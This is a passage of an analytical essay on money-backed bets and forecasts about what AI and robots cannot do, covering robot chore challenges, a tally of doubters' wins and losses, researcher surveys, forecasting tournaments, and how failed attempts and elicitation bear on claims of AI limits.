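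People helped mainly with the training. Operators controlled the robots remotely to record each chore repeatedly, and the company used the recordings to adjust a model it had already trained on many other robot tasks. Most chores required less than nine hours of recordings. A comparison model without the earlier robot training completed none of the chores, which supports the company's view that robots had been short of data.

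In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson said he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had thought that inserting a key or spreading peanut butter needed a sense of force, but the model could use a camera near the gripper to detect how far things bent. He had expected robots to fail because they lacked an ability, as Litt had with AI in mathematics, and the robots turned out not to need it.

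Holson has since set fifteen harder tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, including separating an egg yolk, throwing a yo-yo, putting a cover on a duvet, and getting into a car and fastening the seat belt. Commenters had complained that some of the first cleaning videos showed a robot waving a sponge about, so one new task is to wipe up ketchup and leave no residue. He dropped the ban on speeding up videos because he could not get companies to respect it.

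In April 2026 a robot ran a half marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human world record. Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) reports that it had a map of the course and a crew of handlers. By August humanoid robots had beaten Usain Bolt's sprint record, according to Scientific American, although robots built for one such feat may still fail at folding laundry. These records refute claims that robots cannot run as fast as people, but they give little evidence about whether robots can do housework.

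### Once, and 99.9% of the time

Physical Intelligence reported that its robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average. Holson's rules required one good video, which shows that a robot can do the chore but not how reliably. A robot that succeeds 52% of the time has a 95% chance of producing a good video within four attempts, and one that succeeds 1% of the time has an even chance within 69.

Showing that the robot succeeds at least 99.9% of the time takes a much longer test. A robot that fails an average of once in a thousand attempts would still get through 2,995 in a row about 5% of the time, so a tester who wants to be 95% confident that the robot does better needs about 2,995 sandwiches without a failure. At ten minutes each, that is about three weeks of work without a break. A robot that does ten chores a day would fail about five times a day at a 52% success rate, and about once in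 a hundred days at 99.9%.

Those thousands of attempts would also have to take place in many kitchens. Holson warned that the same robot might fail with a different table, lighting or sock, and that each step towards handling such variety seems to need about ten times as much data. He cut his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six. He said that Waymo's cars were on the road in 2009, but he could not buy a ride until 2024.

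An average success rate measured on ordinary days can also miss failures that happen all at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dark traffic lights. The cars are designed to treat these as four-way stops, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. So many requests came at once that answers were delayed, and waiting cars blocked streets. This system had worked in smaller outages.

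Remote help makes success rates hard to interpret, because a trip can count as a success even if a person had to step in. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether driverless taxis make money. He says people believe interventions happen every few miles, while readers who ride in the cars think they are much rarer. Waymo does not publish the figure. Until it does, people betting on "driverless" cars would do better to agree on how much help is allowed and who can see the logs.

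## How often and how fast the claims were beaten

Doubters have done best on physical work but have rarely bet money on it. Of the twenty claims in the table below, only Jeff Atwood's, about driverless cars, is mainly about a machine acting in the physical world. The others concern games, conversation, exams, pictures, puzzles and mathematics, so the count mostly measures how doubters fare on non-physical tasks.

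The table lists public claims, made under a name or pseudonym, that a machine would fail at a particular task. Each claim also had to be backed by money, either in a bet that an opponent had accepted or in a prize that anyone could claim. The test sets of Hector Levesque and François Chollet qualify because both men said that existing machines lacked what the questions required.

These conditions leave out some well-known cases. Hubert Dreyfus and Rodney Brooks staked no money, Paul Christiano staked only his reputation, and Benjie Holson offered medals. The sponsors of the Fredkin, Ing and Loebner prizes never said that machines would fail. Elon Musk did not accept the offers from Gary Marcus and comma.ai. On balance, leaving these cases out makes the doubters' record look worse than it was. Most of Brooks's predictions about cars and robots have held, and doubters would have won two of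 the bets offered to Musk, on Tesla reaching level 5 in 2021 and on AI overtaking every human by the end of 2025, although Christiano's forecast would have added a defeat.

Daniel Litt's row shows how to calculate the last column. In March 2025, he and Tamay Besiroglu made a bet about the models of March 2030, which gave AI 60 months. Litt told Be Giant that he conceded in early August 2026, after 17 months, so the column shows 17/60, or 28%. For an open bet, the column gives the share of the time that had passed by early December 2026, which doesn't indicate who is ahead.

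| Claim | Year | Time allowed | Outcome | Share of time used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Levy: no program will beat him in a chess match | 1968 | 10 years | Doubter won | 100% |
| Levy again, against Dan McCracken | About 1979 | 5 years | Doubter won | 100% |
| Zia Mahmood: no computer can beat him at bridge | By 1989 | No end date | Withdrawn, about 1996 | – |
| John Tromp: no program will beat him in a Go match | 1997 | To end of 2010 | Doubter won | 100% |
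| Mitch Kapor: no machine will pass the Turing test | 2002 | To end of 2029 | Open | 89% so far |
| Christian Freeling: no program will win one Havannah game in ten | 2002 | 10 years | Beaten in time | About 100% |
| Omar Syed: Arimaa will remain a human game for years | 2003 | To end of 2019 | Beaten in time | About 70% |
| Levesque: programs lack the common sense for his pronoun questions | By 2016 | No end date | Withdrawn by 2018 | – |
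| Matthew Barnett and Besiroglu: AI will reach at most one of seven milestones | 2022 | 45 months, or 93 | Conceded early | 46%, or 22% |
| Vitor: image models will fail on at least three of five scenes | 2022 | 3 years | Beaten in time | 100% |
| Atwood: no level 5 cars for passengers in major cities | 2022 | To start of 2030 | Open | About 60% so far |
| Bryan Caplan: AI will not get an A on five of his six exams | 2023 | 6 years | Open | About 65% so far |
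| Michael Vassar: no AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2023 | "By 2026" | Beaten in time | 83%, or 60% |
| Victor Taelin: no prompt will make a model solve his puzzle | 2024 | Days | Beaten in time | About two days |
| Chollet: language models will fail on ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | No fixed end | Withdrawn, March 2025 | – |
| Marcus: AI will do at most seven of ten tasks | 2024 | 3 years | Open | 64% so far |
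| Litt: AI will not write *Annals*-quality papers alone | 2025 | 60 months | Conceded early | 28% |
| Chollet: machines fail on ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Two yearly contests | Beaten in time | About 100% |
| Chollet: machines fail on ARC-AGI-3 | 2026 | No fixed end | Open | – |
| Daniel Filan: novices cannot get a correct Greek exercise from Claude | 2026 | 44 days | Beaten in time | 2% |

Barnett and Besiroglu made two bets on the same list, and the table treats them as one claim. That claim's percentages are measured to Besiroglu's concession in December 2023, nine months after Barnett's. Vassar's percentage depends on whether "by 2026" meant the start or the end of that year. Zia, Levesque and the ARC-AGI-1 prize count as withdrawn because nobody met the terms while the money was on offer. A machine did pass Chollet's 85% mark, but outside the prize rules.

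### Counts by device and decade

| Group | Beaten in time | Conceded early | Doubter won | Withdrawn | Open | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bets between named people | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 11 |
| Standing offers | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Prizes tied to a test set | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Cash dares | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **All** | **7** | **2** | **3** | **3** | **5** | **20** |
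| 1960s to 1990s, one claim in each decade | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2000s | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 2010s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2020s | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 12 |

Doubters lost nine of the twelve settled claims. They won three of the seven settled bets against a named opponent, about what evenly matched sides would expect at even odds, but none of the five settled offers open to everyone. A doubter loses a public offer as soon as anyone succeeds, whereas in a bet the named opponent has to find a machine that can do the task, as Darren Cook failed to do when he could not get the program Zen for his match with Tromp.

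Doubters have lost every settled claim made since 2000. Their three wins came from earlier claims, and in each the doubter played the machine himself.

The doubters' bad run is not just an effect of timing. A backer can win a bet on any day, while a doubter has to wait for the deadline, so recent bets that have already ended are mostly ones that machines won quickly. But even if we count only claims whose deadlines have passed, which leaves out Litt's, doubters have lost eight of eleven, including all eight made since 2000.

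If the five open bets are all settled, doubters will have won between three (18%) and eight (47%) of the seventeen claims, depending on how many of the five they win.

Twelve cases are far too few for a reliable rate. Even if they were independent, nine defeats in twelve would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 43% to 95%. They are also far from independent. Levy accounts for two of the doubters' three wins. Seven of the nine defeats came after 2022, mostly because language models improved rapidly, so those seven are largely the result of one event.

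Five of the nine defeated claims survived for at least 60% of their allotted time. Litt's, Filan's, and Barnett and Besiroglu's were defeated in the first half, and Taelin's may have been too. Two of these four defeats were concessions, though, and AI reached Barnett and Besiroglu's second milestone only in July 2025, 88% of the way to their earlier deadline.

The slower defeats may have come sooner than the record shows, because some machines were tested only at the end. By Scott Alexander's own grading, an image model had already met Vitor's terms in December 2024, six months before the deadline.

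### How claims get into the record

The public record is skewed towards AI's successes. When a stranger beat Taelin's puzzle within days, people wrote about it, but a challenge that nobody beats usually ends without an announcement. There may be many of these, and each would support the doubters. Bets between named people are less affected, because both sides know when the bet is due to be settled and at least one of them wants to be paid.

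A bet also needs two sides that disagree, so claims with an obvious answer rarely become bets. Nobody will bet that a robot can rewire a house next month, and few people will now bet that AI cannot write a school essay, so doubters and backers both miss their easiest wins. This should push the results towards an even split, and the offers to Musk suggest that it also removes some bets that doubters would have won.

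Doubters also choose tasks at which machines are failing at the time. This favours the doubter, because those tasks are harder for machines than the average task. But people notice and argue about a failure mostly when machines have come close to succeeding. Vitor and Alexander bet on pictures of a fox wearing lipstick because DALL-E 2 could already draw the fox and the lipstick. The next model may therefore fix the latest mistake a critic picks.

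Prize money also affects the result by attracting people to the task. ARC-AGI-2 drew 1,455 teams in its first contest, and some of them spent months on puzzles that have no other use. Without the prize, the score would surely have risen more slowly. Claims with a prize are therefore beaten sooner than similar claims without one, which is a reason not to apply their timetable to tasks that nobody is paid to automate.

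Concessions push the count in the same direction, since a doubter who gives up early cannot win later on a technicality or because progress stalls. Litt might have won if AI had never learned to write number theory papers reliably, although that now looks unlikely. Together, these effects probably exaggerate how often doubters lose, but nobody can say by how much.

### Researchers' forecasts, task by task

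A survey avoids some of these problems because the organiser asks everyone about the same tasks, whether or not anyone is arguing about them. In 2016 Katja Grace, who runs a project on AI forecasting, asked researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences when machines would reach 32 milestones, and 352 replied. The milestones ranged from folding laundry to proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal.

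Several years later, Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the researchers' median dates with what had happened. By his count, they had expected six milestones too early and six too late. They had expected AI to write a passable high-school history essay in 2023, the year he judged that it had done so. Their clearest mistake was about the video game Angry Birds, since they had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players by then, and it had not.

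Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, asking the same questions of about 740 researchers, most of them new. When Alexander checked these forecasts in 2023, he found nine milestones that AI had reached earlier than the median forecast and none that it had reached later. The earliest forecast date was 2024, however, so none of the forecasts could yet have proved too optimistic.

Other results from the same survey are harder to excuse. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed, and Alexander's judges ruled that it met five milestones the researchers had expected to take four to ten years. The researchers also gave future dates for things AI had already done. A program had beaten top professionals at poker in 2019, yet the median forecast for when AI would play well enough to win the World Series of Poker was 2027.

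Alexander suggests that many people give a number of years that sounds reasonable instead of calculating one. He cites Platt's law, a half-serious observation that forecasts always put transformative AI about thirty years away. If researchers had learned nothing between the surveys and repeated the same numbers of years, every date would have moved by six years, but the median date moved by three. This habit does little harm while progress is slow, but it produces large errors when progress speeds up.

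The forecasts also depended on how the question was worded. In 2016 the researchers were asked when machines would outperform people at lower cost, and their median answer was 2061 for every task and 2138 for every occupation. The two questions describe nearly the same event, so a 77-year gap makes the answers a poor guide to when it will happen, even if forecasts of narrower milestones are accurate on average.

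The gap for mathematics has widened since Alexander's grading. In 2016 the median forecast for AI proving theorems at the level of a top journal was 2066, and in 2022 it was 2037. In May 2026 Timothy Gowers said he would have recommended OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's conjecture to the *Annals*. If that counts, AI beat the first forecast by forty years and the second by eleven. In 2025 Litt expected machines to produce high-quality mathematical research within a couple of decades. He was no more sceptical than his colleagues in AI had been three years earlier, but he was one of the few who bet money on a date.

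Physical tasks went differently. The 2016 researchers expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best humans by the middle of 2021. Robots could fold an inside-out T-shirt by the end of 2025, but Holson had allowed them ten times as long as he took himself. The 2016 researchers were nearly right about running. They expected a robot to beat the best humans over five kilometres in 2026, and in April of that year one ran a half marathon in Beijing faster than the human record. The 2022 researchers had postponed the five-kilometre forecast to 2032.

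### A tournament with scores

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had 169 participants, including experts in particular fields and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on forecasting questions. They assigned probabilities to outcomes, so we can see how surprised each group should have been. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known.

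| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, contest problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Christiano lost to Eliezer Yudkowsky after giving an AI less than an 8% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025. That was about the same as the experts' forecast and more than three times the superforecasters'. Yudkowsky gained one bit of credit from Christiano, and by the same measure he would have gained almost three from the superforecasters.

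The four outcomes came from the same improvement in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than four. Still, two groups with no stake in a public dispute made the same mistake as the doubters who had bet, so selection for fame cannot explain all of the doubters' losses in the 2020s.

The forecasters were too cautious about AI, but not about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become far cheaper than it did. The superforecasters' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high.

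Across all 38 questions, the experts were about as accurate as the other group, and the typical individual did no better than a rule that continued the current trend. The rule had an advantage because many of the questions were about things that change slowly. But Barnett had also gone wrong by not checking where existing trends were heading.

Metaculus, whose users forecast thousands of questions, also did worse on AI. Alexander cites Vasco Grilo's analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, in which the site's forecasts beat a simple formula based on past frequency by 1.25 points overall but by only 0.88 on the 56 questions about AI. A less favourable assessment published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that the AI forecasts narrowly beat chance. It adds that most of them came due before or just after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they are weak evidence about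 forecasting since then.

### Optimists who missed

Forecasts that machines *would* do something have failed for as long as the field has existed. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years computers would win the chess championship and write music that critics valued. The chess prediction was off by thirty years. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to 1994, give or take ten years, so the predicted date had gone from sixteen years away to twenty-four.

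Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original sources for many such predictions and concluded that early optimism was real, but that people often exaggerate it. Writers often quote Simon's 1960 statement that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in context he also expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article's other errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald", make his denial believable.

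Researchers at the time were more divided than their most famous colleagues. Donald Michie, Levy's host in Edinburgh, reported a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists about when machines would reach adult human intelligence. In the survey, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. The first group was wrong. The largest group was the most cautious, and its forecast held until at least 2022. Someone who knows only the famous quotations would think the whole field was foolish, and someone who knows only the famous bets might think the same of all doubters.

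Recent optimists have missed dates too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its twelve forecasts by mid-August and judged that only one had come true. The four misses were these:

- Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years
- Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025
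- OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025
- Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025

The site picks the most prominent forecasts, so it has the same selection problem as the famous bets, but in the opposite direction. Its verdicts are also open to dispute. It judged Hinton by the number of American radiologists, which rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. The increase shows that hospitals still needed radiologists, but not whether software read scans better than they did. The only success it recorded was Yudkowsky's forecast of the Olympiad gold medal. He had given it a higher probability than Christiano did, but 16% was too low to count as predicting it.

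*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027, is a better test because it included numerical predictions. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted speed. At that rate, progress predicted to take twelve months would take about eighteen.

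The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The forecasters expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded their forecast, at an annual rate of about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion.

The group graded its own predictions, and the 65% depends on how it combined the results. Seven of the fifteen measurable predictions were about computing power, so it averaged by category to keep these from dominating. A plain median of the individual predictions gives 84%. Either way, the scenario was too fast, but by much less than Simon's. Its qualitative account of the year's developments was mostly correct. At 65% of the scenario's speed, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When the group also allowed for slower growth in computing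 power and staff, its model gave mid-2028 to mid-2030. Two of its members expect the step to start later, with median dates of 2029 and the early 2030s for full automation of coding.

### One critic's record

In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu reviewed the predictions of well-known futurists and found them mostly wrong. Ray Kurzweil, the backer in the bet with Kapor, had a reputation for being right 86% of the time, but Luu scored the same predictions at 7%. Luu later reviewed Ed Zitron, whom he calls the most widely cited AI sceptic he has seen. For *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, he had ChatGPT list Zitron's predictions, then read the original posts and removed the predictions that nobody could check.

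He found Zitron wrong about almost every prediction whose deadline had passed. Zitron had said that Google's target of 500 million Gemini users by the end of 2025 was so unrealistic that its chief executive deserved to be fired. Gemini reached 750 million. Zitron had also called Meta a dying company in November 2024. Meta's revenue rose from $135 billion in 2023 to $201 billion in 2025.

Zitron had also argued that language models could not improve much because they had stopped getting better at avoiding made-up statements. Luu thinks this was a mistake even at the time, since a program could already run a model's code, detect the errors and have the model try again.

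Luu plainly dislikes Zitron's work, and many of the predictions are about companies' finances, so a doubter could be wrong about profits and still right about what AI can do. But Luu's method is sounder than collecting someone's most embarrassing quotations. He left out one popular example that would have helped his case, because Zitron had actually predicted that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a great deal more money, and it raised the money.

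Luu also noticed that Zitron made fewer dated predictions after several had failed, and had written that attaching dates was not very useful. Kurzweil's and Zitron's followers can keep their views indefinitely by moving the date, but a bettor cannot, which is why Litt and Barnett had to admit they were wrong.

### Narrow tasks and broad change

Doubters can be wrong about what a machine will do while optimists are wrong about how soon it will change the world. Someone who says machines can't do a task is proved wrong when one system does it, even slowly and at great expense. Optimists about broad change are right only if machines do a large part of the work in many occupations, reliably enough for employers to depend on them, and businesses reorganise around them. If software did learn to read many scans well, Hinton's forecast failed at that later stage, because employers still had more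 work for radiologists than before.

In December 2022, three months before he conceded his bet on the milestones, Barnett expected AI to excel at college exams within a few years, but his median estimate for when AI would transform human life was still in the 2040s.

The 2020s fit this combination so far. Litt, Vitor and the superforecasters underestimated machines on particular tasks, while Musk and Altman promised too much for 2025. Vitor's mistake about those five pictures is permanent, but an optimist who was wrong about 2025 may still turn out to be right about 2035.

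Some people have now bet on broad change itself. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes one such bet, on American economic growth, by William MacAskill and his partners. They staked a quarter as much as their opponents, so they need only a 20% chance of being right to break even on average, and losing would not show that they had judged badly. Andrew Ho put up $200,000 of the opponents' $240,000.

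Caplan has another such bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, on whether the world economy will change drastically by the end of 2044. Caplan reports in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that Karnofsky himself thinks his side would have lost in every earlier twenty-year period. Past growth therefore favours Caplan, as the past record of new technologies had seemed to favour him on the exams. The past record is more relevant to this bet, which is about the whole economy, than to the exam bet, which was about one kind of machine.

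The writer Freddie deBoer has offered a bet with a nearer date, that the American economy will still look fairly normal on 14 February 2029. As *zeshen's Shortform* gives the terms, deBoer wins only if unemployment is no higher than 18%, no official occupational category has lost half its jobs, and national output is no more than 35% above its February 2026 level. That leaves a lot of room for AI to matter, since output could grow by 10% a year for three years and deBoer could still win. The user zeshen would take deBoer's side on everything except the occupations, some of which are so small that one could easily lose half its jobs.

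Caplan's exam bet falls due on 30 January 2029, two weeks before deBoer's. Caplan could well lose that month, and deBoer could then win his bet.

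## What a failed attempt shows about what AI cannot do

Most of the doubters had watched a machine fail at the task, or at something close to it, before they bet. The failures were real, but showing that AI cannot do a task takes very different evidence from showing that it can. One correct solution proves that a system can do a task at least sometimes. A claim that AI cannot do it covers every prompt, tool and budget and, if it has no date, every system that anyone will ever build. Nobody can try all of these, so a failed attempt can only make the claim more likely, by an amount that depends on how good the attempt was.

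### Counting failed attempts

Suppose somebody thinks there is a probability *p* that a system has some ability, and that a competent attempt would reveal the ability, if it exists, with probability *d*. If the system has the ability, *n* independent attempts all miss it with probability (1 − *d*)ⁿ. If it lacks the ability, every attempt is certain to fail. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

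chance that the ability exists after *n* failures = *p*(1 − *d*)ⁿ / (*p*(1 − *d*)ⁿ + 1 − *p*).

Suppose there is an even chance at the start that a system can do a task (*p* = 0.5), and that each attempt would reveal the ability one time in ten if the system had it (*d* = 0.1). A system with the ability would fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), so ten failures leave a 26% chance that the system can do the task.

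The formula assumes that each attempt is an independent chance to succeed. Running the same bad prompt ten times is effectively one attempt, which lowers the probability only to 47%. Repeats don't correct for a misleading prompt, but they are more useful when a model fails by chance, because its answers vary between runs.

| Chance that one attempt reveals the ability | Chance the ability exists after ten failures, starting from 50% | Failures needed to bring it below 5% |
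|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47% | 293 |
| 10% | 26% | 28 |
| 30% | 3% | 9 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |

Five excellent attempts are therefore better evidence than a hundred careless ones. Nobody knows *d* exactly, but testers can estimate it by trying their method on something they already know the model can do. It was clearly low for the first prompts people tried on the A::B puzzle, since better prompts solved the puzzle within two days. The starting probability also matters, and it should not be very low for a famous challenge, because people argue mostly about tasks that machines have nearly managed.

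### Better help for the same model

Better elicitation raises *d*. Researchers can measure its effect by changing the help a model gets while leaving the model alone.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one of the largest such experiments. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026. The models could use far more text than testers usually allow. When a model's record of its work grew too long, the software replaced the older part with a summary. Each model could submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs it learned whether each answer was right, and in the other half only that the answer had been saved.

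| Test set | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget in the experiment | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from submitting more than once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| TerminalBench, tasks on a computer's command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 10.4 points |
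| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 14.4 points |
| HealthBench, medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 14.2 points |

The two gains overlap, so they should not be added. They are also averages, and models differ widely. The FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems, so 11.7 points is about one and a half problems. Even so, a low score on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam could partly reflect the token budget, while more tokens alone probably would not change a low score on SWE-Bench Pro at the usual budget by much.

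The scoring was generous, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even when the model had no way to identify the right one. On most of the test sets, solve rates fell when McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer. Generous scoring is suitable for testing whether a system can ever produce the solution, but not whether it can help users who cannot check the answers, like the people who tried Filan's Greek exercise.

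Newer models generally made better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while the later ones mostly kept improving. A tester who keeps the same small budget year after year will therefore underestimate each new generation's ability by more than the last. ByteDance's *EdgeBench* (2026) found that scores depend on time in a similar way. Over about 38,000 hours of work by AI agents on 134 tasks, the average score rose along a smooth S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of the time spent, so a test that stops after an hour gives only one point on such a curve.

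The software around a model can matter as much as the budget. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. It also cites an audit of 4,766 papers that tested language models, in which the typical paper relied on systems about 11 points behind the best available at the time on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. A paper about what "language models" fail to do therefore often describes systems that others have already passed.

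Testers can't simply reuse the prompt that worked best last time. According to *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025), detailed instructions that help an older model such as GPT-4o can hinder a newer one such as GPT-5. Some improvements also make it unclear whose ability was tested. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a stronger model wrote software and procedures for a weaker one to use. GPT-5.4-mini gained more from this than Gemini-3.5-flash, which was already better. But on one test set, about what characters in stories believe, the best procedures reduced the questions to fixed rules. The weaker model could then answer them, but the stronger one had already done much of the reasoning.

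### Proofs that a design cannot do something

Some "cannot" claims rest on mathematics instead of failed attempts. One of the simplest concerns recurrent and state-space models, which read a text one token at a time and keep a memory of fixed size. A memory of *b* bits can be in at most 2ᵇ different states. There are twice as many strings of *b* + 1 zeros and ones, so at least two of them must leave the memory in the same state. From then on the model will behave the same way after either string, so it cannot repeat both correctly, however it is trained or prompted.

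The proof assumes that the model cannot look back at the text. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) describes recurrent and state-space models that can, because researchers trained them to use tools, including a search command that returned every place where a pattern occurred in the text. With this command, the models solved a reasoning task on networks of 1,000 points. The theorem is still true, but it does not cover models that can search the text.

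A similar limit applies to a transformer, which does a fixed number of rounds of computing for each token it writes. If its next token has to be the answer, the length of the question limits how much computing it can do, and some problems need more. A model that writes out its working does more computing with each token and can read its earlier results. A proof about immediate answers therefore doesn't apply to a model that writes ten thousand tokens first, as reasoning models routinely do.

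Less formal arguments from a model's design can fail in the same way, as Litt's argument from missing abilities did. Anyone arguing this way has to show both that the design lacks something and that the task can't be done without it. Turing's 1937 proof meets that standard because it covers every digital computer, including any that a model might use as a tool. Few of the tasks people bet on resemble the one in his proof.

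### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 six researchers at Apple published the best-known recent argument that failed attempts had revealed a basic limit. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made harder in small steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves, which is 2ⁿ − 1 for *n* disks. The other puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers, rearranging blocks, and ferrying actors and their agents across a river so that no actor was ever with another actor's agent unless their own agent was there too.

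The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. They had up to 64,000 tokens and no tools, and tried each size of puzzle 25 times. Every model did well on small puzzles, but its accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger ones. In the Tower of Hanoi this happened at about seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also began to use fewer tokens on reasoning, although they had plenty left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the current approach might be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

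Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote largely with Anthropic's Claude Opus. His best point was that six or more pairs cannot cross the river in a boat that holds three people, so the models had scored zero on puzzles with no solution. He also argued that models cut long lists of moves short, sometimes with a note that this was to avoid a very long answer. When he asked for a program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one. He ran only a few trials, and the program is a textbook exercise, so this shows that the models could reproduce the method but not that they could carry it out.

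His argument about length was weaker. By his own estimate, 64,000 tokens were enough to list the moves for about twelve disks, but the models collapsed at around eight. In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first wrong move with eight disks typically came around move 40 of 255. A model only abbreviating its answer would not have made an illegal move so early. They accepted his point about the river puzzle, limited it to fewer than six pairs, and dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve disks.

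A Spanish team (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that no answer had to be long. The model still struggled from about eight disks, which supports Apple's claim. Letting two copies of the model work together made things worse, because they often moved disks back and forth without making progress. In the river-crossing puzzle, however, size alone did not explain the difficulty. The model reliably took 100 pairs across when the boat held four people, but had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

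### A million moves without a mistake

Lawsen's reply includes a calculation that people often use to argue that language models cannot do long tasks. A model that gets each token right 99.99% of the time has a 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without an error. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes nobody corrects errors along the way.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) corrected errors at every step. It used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without long reasoning, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each request gave the model the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for only the next move and the resulting position. The software collected independent answers until one had three more votes than any other. It threw out answers that were badly formatted or longer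 than 750 tokens, because these were more often wrong. The system made every move correctly.

If an answer is right with probability *q* and only one wrong answer competes with it, the right one wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *q*) / *q*)ᵏ),

where *k* is the lead required. With one error in a thousand and a lead of three, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps, so the chance of a perfect run of a million moves is about 99.9%. Without voting it is practically zero. With one error in a hundred, the same vote would give only about a 34% chance of a perfect run, though a larger lead would raise it.

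The method depends on errors being mostly independent. If a model tends to make the same wrong move, voting will confirm the mistake. One step took 18 rounds of voting, which suggests that this nearly happened. People also divided up the task and supplied the strategy, so, as with the A::B challenge, the result does not show that a model could devise the plan itself. Apple had found that the strategy alone did not help a model that had to write out the whole solution at once, so the short steps and the voting probably made the difference.

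A weaker model made the million moves with a better procedure, which counts against a fundamental barrier but does not refute what Shojaee and colleagues observed. Their experiments also had no human comparison. Few people could write down 255 moves in one go without an error, and nobody takes that as proof that people cannot reason. Some limit on size still seems to apply when models work unaided. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, on nine families of puzzles and still reported limits tied to complexity.

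### Should a model be allowed tools?

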